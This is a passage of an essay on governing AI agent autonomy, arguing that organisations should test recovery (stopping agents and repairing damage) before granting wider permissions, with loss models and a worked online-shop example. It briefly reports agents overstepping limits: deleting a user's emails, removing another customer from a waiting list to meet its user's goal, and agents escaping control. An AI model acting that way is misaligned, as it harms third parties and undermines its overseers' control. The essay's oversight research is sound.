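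Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer would submit evidence that the agent stays within that level, and would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the environment. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to show that they can repair damage the agent causes. It also leaves the design of the off switch as an open question, which is a serious gap at the highest level of autonomy, where the switch is the user's only control.

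The oil company ExxonMobil separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent there that finds and fixes gaps in drilling data. It could run whole workflows alone, but the company has a person supervise it because a badly run repair job can corrupt other data. Another agent helps engineers interpret oil-field reports and is only allowed to give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

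Reversibility affects how much autonomy an ExxonMobil agent gets. Zheng and colleagues suggest improving rollback before letting the data agent move from giving advice to acting, but they don't require anyone to test the rollback. They call the agent's repairs reversible while warning that a bad one could spread errors to other systems. A drill would show how much of that spread a team can reverse.

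Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose promoting an agent one skill at a time. The agent begins by observing, then drafts in isolation, then drafts for approval and finally acts alone. For each block of outputs, they calculate a correction rate:

ρ = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs

Once the agent has started drafting, each promotion requires all of the following:

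- ρ is lower than it was three blocks earlier.
- ρ is at or below a set limit.
- If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, enough outputs reach its quality threshold.
- A person authorises the promotion.

Suppose an employee corrected 8 of the shop agent's 100 address changes three blocks ago and 2 of the latest 100. With a limit of 3% and no automatic scorer, a manager could promote the agent. An agent that needed no corrections in either block would fail because its correction rate had not fallen, but that flaw is easy to fix. A harder problem is that corrections also fall when reviewers stop checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

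An agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises too far or it receives unfamiliar requests. Demotion takes away the agent's authority but does nothing about the mistakes it has already made.

*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a later proposal by the same researchers, comes closer to a recovery condition. It has an agent turn tasks it repeats into fixed scripts. Before a script can take over any work, the system checks that the version it would fall back on still runs with its model, instructions and tools. If the check fails, the system doesn't promote the script. This tests whether the older version can handle future work, but not whether past errors can be repaired. At the shop, the older version could serve the next customer while the wrong addresses stayed in the database.

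*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent's authority should grow or shrink with current evidence. For example, a company might approve a trading agent on the assumption that markets are calm. If they become turbulent, the agent's limits shrink even though the agent hasn't changed. The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority, so it can reject an order approved under version 41 if version 42 takes effect before the order goes out.

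That would help with containment, since actions approved earlier could otherwise remain in a queue after the agent loses its authority. But Shajari tested the system only with simulated trading. Shajari also uses "recovery" to mean that the agent regains authority, which doesn't require anyone to show that they can repair a bad trade.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents in live use that repair faults in Microsoft's cloud network. Agents gain autonomy based on their success rate, their speed, and how rarely they take unnecessary actions, are overridden by staff or need a rollback. Every action must be reversible, and the system saves a device's settings before changing them. Malik reports that all automatic rollbacks finished within their time limits. However, an agent that never needs a rollback could gain autonomy without anyone having seen its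 actions successfully reversed.

| Proposal | Evidence for more autonomy | Does it test recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The agent behaves at the certified level | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability, with a judgement of risk and reversibility | No |
| Weber and Taneja, apprenticeship | Falling corrections and a person's approval | No, only competence |
| Weber and Taneja, scripts | The script works as the older version did, and a person approves | Partly: the older version must still run |
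| Shajari | Evidence that fits current conditions | No |
| Malik | Success, speed, few overrides and few rollbacks | Partly: rollbacks occur in use, but promotion requires no test of them |

Two schemes from autumn 2026, *Soei* and *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, also promote agents based on verified results and demote them automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both widening autonomy in phases and testing incident response, but list these as separate practices. Bilal and colleagues connect them in a template that links each level of autonomy to permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and rollback duties. They present it as a design proposal, without evidence that it works at every level.

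### The argument for a recovery condition

The argument has six premises:

1. An agent that passes tests of competence will still sometimes do harm.
2. Wider permissions or less supervision increase the harm it can do before a person steps in.
3. How much of that harm lasts depends partly on how quickly people stop the agent and how much they can repair.
4. Organisations often don't know how well they can do either until they try.
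5. For some permissions, trying costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
6. A failed attempt does the least damage before the permission takes effect, while the agent can keep working under its old limits.

For those permissions, an organisation should therefore demonstrate recovery before it lets the agent do more.

Real incidents support much of this. Summer Yue's email agent had behaved well for weeks before it deleted her messages, and Jason Lemkin and PocketOS were both wrong about what they could restore. These cases can't show how common such misjudgements are, but most of ISACA's respondents didn't know how long a shutdown would take, which suggests that the problem isn't rare.

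The least certain premise is that testing recovery is less of a burden than the harm it prevents. This is plausible for permission to edit customer records but implausible for permission to read a stock list. The argument therefore supports requiring a recovery test only for some permissions.

### A simple model of the loss

A rough formula helps to tell these permissions apart:

loss = harmful actions per minute × time to stop × average cost per action

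Suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions a minute and staff need 30 minutes to stop it. Of the 300 actions, 5% are irreversible and cost $2,000 each. Staff repair the rest at $20 each. The total loss is $35,700, an average of $119 per action.

| Case | Actions per minute | Time to stop | Irreversible | Total loss | Of which repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 30 minutes | 5% | $35,700 | $5,700 |
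| Faster agent | 100 | 30 minutes | 5% | $357,000 | $57,000 |
| Faster agent, faster stop | 100 | 3 minutes | 5% | $35,700 | $5,700 |
| More irreversible actions | 10 | 30 minutes | 20% | $124,800 | $4,800 |

If an agent works ten times faster, a company has to stop it in a tenth of the time to keep the loss the same. People who have to phone each other can seldom stop an agent within three minutes, so a company that speeds up its agents will need automatic limits.

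When a fifth of the actions are irreversible, even free repair would save only $4,800 of the $124,800 loss. If an employee had to approve actions in advance and caught nine in ten of the irreversible ones, the loss would fall to $16,800.

The repair bill is small, at $20 for each of those actions, only if repair works. If the backup proved unusable and every action cost $2,000, the loss would be $600,000. Even a 10% chance of that would add about $56,000 to the original case's expected loss of $35,700. Testing a restore is valuable mainly because it can reveal this kind of failure.

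The share of irreversible actions is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classified 536 agent tools and labelled 115 irreversible, which is 21.5% of the total but 56.7% of the tools that change anything. With the other inputs unchanged, raising the share from 0.8% to 56.7% raises the loss from about $11,000 to about $340,000.

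Neither figure measures the share of harmful actions that are irreversible. Anthropic included harmless actions and used its own model to classify the actions. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools regardless of how often agents use them, and their labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels. A company would learn more about its own agent's irreversible harm from a week of that agent's logs.

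The model also assumes a steady stream of similar actions. That assumption fits the shop's deletions well, but not PocketOS, where a single command did nearly all the damage. The model treats time and irreversibility as separate, although delay can make harm permanent. For example, a wrong address is easy to correct only until the parcel leaves.

Finally, the formula covers only one incident, but a year's loss also depends on how many incidents occur. Tests of competence mainly reduce the number of incidents, while tests of recovery reduce the loss from each one, so passing one kind of test is a poor reason to skip the other.

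### Objections and replies

Recovery does little about harm that nobody can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve its user's goal, and then couldn't reverse the change. Practising database restores would not have protected that customer's place.

This objection rules out a restore test as the only condition. A better condition would sort actions by how far people can repair them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. A drill can then check that the agent can't take an irreversible action without approval. A delay can also make some irreversible actions reversible, as when the shop holds a courier booking for an hour.

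Another worry is that passing drills makes people overconfident. Ten straight passes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%, and a restore can look perfect while destroying legitimate work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent create a database table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also erased the new row.

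Better scoring solves part of this problem because observers can check that genuine changes survive. But total harm could still rise if a pass leads a company to grant a permission it would otherwise have refused. Halving the loss per incident doesn't reduce total harm if the new permission triples the number of incidents. A pass should therefore remove one obstacle to the permission, but the company should still require evidence of competence and limit what the agent can do. Companies that hold no drills can also be overconfident, and they are less likely to find out.

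Malik reports that repair times fell from hours to minutes when agents handled network faults alone, so making them wait for approval would leave customers without service for longer. He gives few details of the measurements, but it is believable that repair times fell.

A company can reduce the delay by preparing the drill while the agent works under its old limits. Suppose preparation still postpones a permission by two weeks, in which the agent would have saved $2,000 in staff time. If the preparation halves a loss of $35,700, it saves $17,850 per incident. The delay then saves money on average if the chance of such an incident is above about 11% over the period in which the preparation helps.

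However, a company's rivals may not wait, so a voluntary condition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for applying the same rule to everyone in a market. Hurrying can also lose a company more time than it saves. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July 2026, lost control of its agents again within a day, and later had to stop much more of its work.

A small firm may have nobody to run a recovery drill, but its suppliers could do some of the work, since a hosting company can test its restore system once for thousands of customers. The firm would still need to check its own set-up, because a supplier's test won't reveal that a label printer uses the same key as the agent. That check might take an afternoon for a single database table. If it costs more than the likely loss, the permission should be exempt from the recovery requirement. A firm that can afford neither the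 check nor the loss has good reason to keep requiring human approval for the agent's actions.

Drills also go out of date when the model changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a track record applies to one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, so it may no longer hold if any of them changes. Such changes weaken tests of competence and detection more than restore tests, which stay valid until the database changes.

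After an update, the company also needs a way to restore the old model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and keeping the old settings, tool versions and memory format it requires. Reloading the old instructions may not be enough if the new version has changed how the agent stores its memories.

The last objection is that people lose the skill to take over from the agent. An employee who hasn't corrected an address by hand for a year may struggle when 200 need correcting in an afternoon. A drill passed before the agent started doing the work would not reveal this.

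There is little direct evidence on how fast such skills fade. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Many people therefore seem to keep watching after they stop approving each step, though the figures don't show whether they could do the work themselves. The shop could have employees handle one address change in twenty and include manual work in every drill. Both would take up some of the time the agent saves.

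### Four designs

A fixed gate would require the same drill before every increase in autonomy. It is easy to audit, and regulators use something similar when a new nuclear reactor moves above 5% power. But a shop would have to run the same drill to let its agent read stock levels as to let it issue refunds. Staff might request one very broad permission to avoid repeating the drill. That would go against the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* to widen authority for one kind of action at a time.

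Scaling the recovery requirement to an action's reversibility avoids this problem. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much an agent may do alone in each. The last column adds a recovery condition that would suit each class.

| Class | Their suggested default | A matching condition for more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act alone | None |
| Restorable | Act, then notify | A restore test that also checks later changes |
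| Compensable at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | A test of the compensation, with a spending limit |
| Hard to recover | Ask each time | A full drill, with a small trial before any wider use |
| Irreversible | Never act alone | Approval stays, whatever the drill shows |

The main difficulty is assigning an action to the right class. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so whether the action was reversible depended on the browser. They conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify autonomy. A company would have to test the undo on its own systems.

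A recovery test should cover an action's worst plausible outcome. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines a strict test in which people or software must be able to undo every possible outcome within a set budget. If they can't, the agent should ask a person before acting.

A single score can hide the problem. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) lets an agent act alone if this figure is high enough:

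rollback confidence = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach) × (1 − reversibility)

Restarting a server has a reversibility of 0.1, and restoring earlier settings has 0.9. A restart with a tenth of the largest reach scores 0.91, slightly better than the 0.90 for restoring settings with the largest reach. Letting a small reach offset low reversibility may be sensible for servers, but it would be a bad rule for medical records, where disclosing one patient's diagnosis affects few people but is permanent.

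Continuous review, as in Shajari's system, adjusts permissions as evidence arrives, so it can respond to a new model or a rise in errors much sooner than an annual drill can. It can also compare measures. For example, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts it as a reason not to promote an agent if people approve more of its work unchanged while rollbacks become more common. But continuous review still needs scheduled drills, because a month without incidents provides almost no evidence about recovery, even if it provides plenty about competence.

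Lawmakers could instead make companies pay for the harm their agents cause, without requiring them to show recovery first. Each company could then choose the cheapest precautions, and insurers might offer lower premiums to those that pass drills. This works best when victims can identify the company and the company can pay. A firm with $50,000 in assets has little more financial reason to prevent a $357,000 loss than a $50,000 one, because either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would need data on agent incidents that hardly anyone collects consistently, and some victims would still never learn whose agent had harmed them.

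The best design is probably to require that recovery be shown before an agent gets a new permission, with stricter requirements for actions that are harder to undo, and to review permissions continuously to decide when they should end. Liability also helps because it gives companies a reason to care whether their recovery drills are realistic, but on its own it comes too late for customers who have already lost their data.

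### A condition for one permission

After its incident, the invented online shop let its agent change delivery addresses only with an employee's approval. Suppose it now wants to drop that approval for orders that haven't shipped. It first narrows the permission so that less can go wrong:

- The agent can change only the order the customer is asking about, and can't delete accounts or schedule jobs.
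- The database suspends the agent's key if it attempts more than 20 changes in an hour.
- Each change triggers a message to the customer's existing email address, and courier bookings wait for an hour.
- An employee still approves changes to orders worth more than $500.

Before the permission takes effect, the shop must show that:

1. The agent, with its current model and instructions, has made 299 address changes in a row without an error. That rules out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence, if future requests are similar. Reviewers must also have caught every error that a colleague planted among them.
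2. In a drill on a copy of the system, on a day the staff don't know in advance, they stop all harmful activity within 20 minutes of the first wrong address. This includes scheduled jobs and other agents, and the operations manager is unavailable.
3. Within three hours they correct every wrong address and keep every genuine change. As Chen and colleagues recommend for rollbacks in general, they also check copies of the error in the agent's memory, stored plans and outside systems such as the courier's.
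4. The restore hasn't brought back access that the shop had withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* warns that this can happen, so staff try the revoked keys again afterwards.
5. Staff can reach the affected customers using contact details stored outside the database.

Someone outside the team chooses the scenario and scores the team. If the team passes, a director approves the permission for six months. If the team fails, the agent carries on with an employee approving its changes, and the shop repeats the parts that failed.

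The agent's key is suspended automatically if the agent reaches the hourly limit or tries to delete an account, or if monitoring stops working. The shop returns to approving every change on the same day if:

- a parcel leaves with a wrong address, or a customer reports a change that nobody requested
- the vendor changes the model, or the shop changes the agent's instructions or tools
- a routine restore test fails
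- another program starts using the agent's key
- the six months end without a new drill.

The duty engineer can withdraw the permission without asking anyone, but only the director can give it back. The shop has to repeat different checks depending on why the permission was withdrawn. It needs new evidence of competence and detection if the model is new, and another test of stopping the agent if a program shares the key.

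With these limits, a sudden fault could change at most 20 addresses before the database suspended the key. Correcting them at $20 each would cost $400. If the hold on courier bookings also failed and all 20 parcels went to strangers, the loss would be $40,000 at $2,000 per parcel, so the shop should test the hold as carefully as the restore. A slower fault could stay below the hourly limit for days, and the messages to customers are the main protection against that.

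The same evidence wouldn't justify letting the agent issue refunds. The shop might never get the money back, so a spending limit and an employee's approval for larger refunds would matter more than how quickly the team can restore a database.
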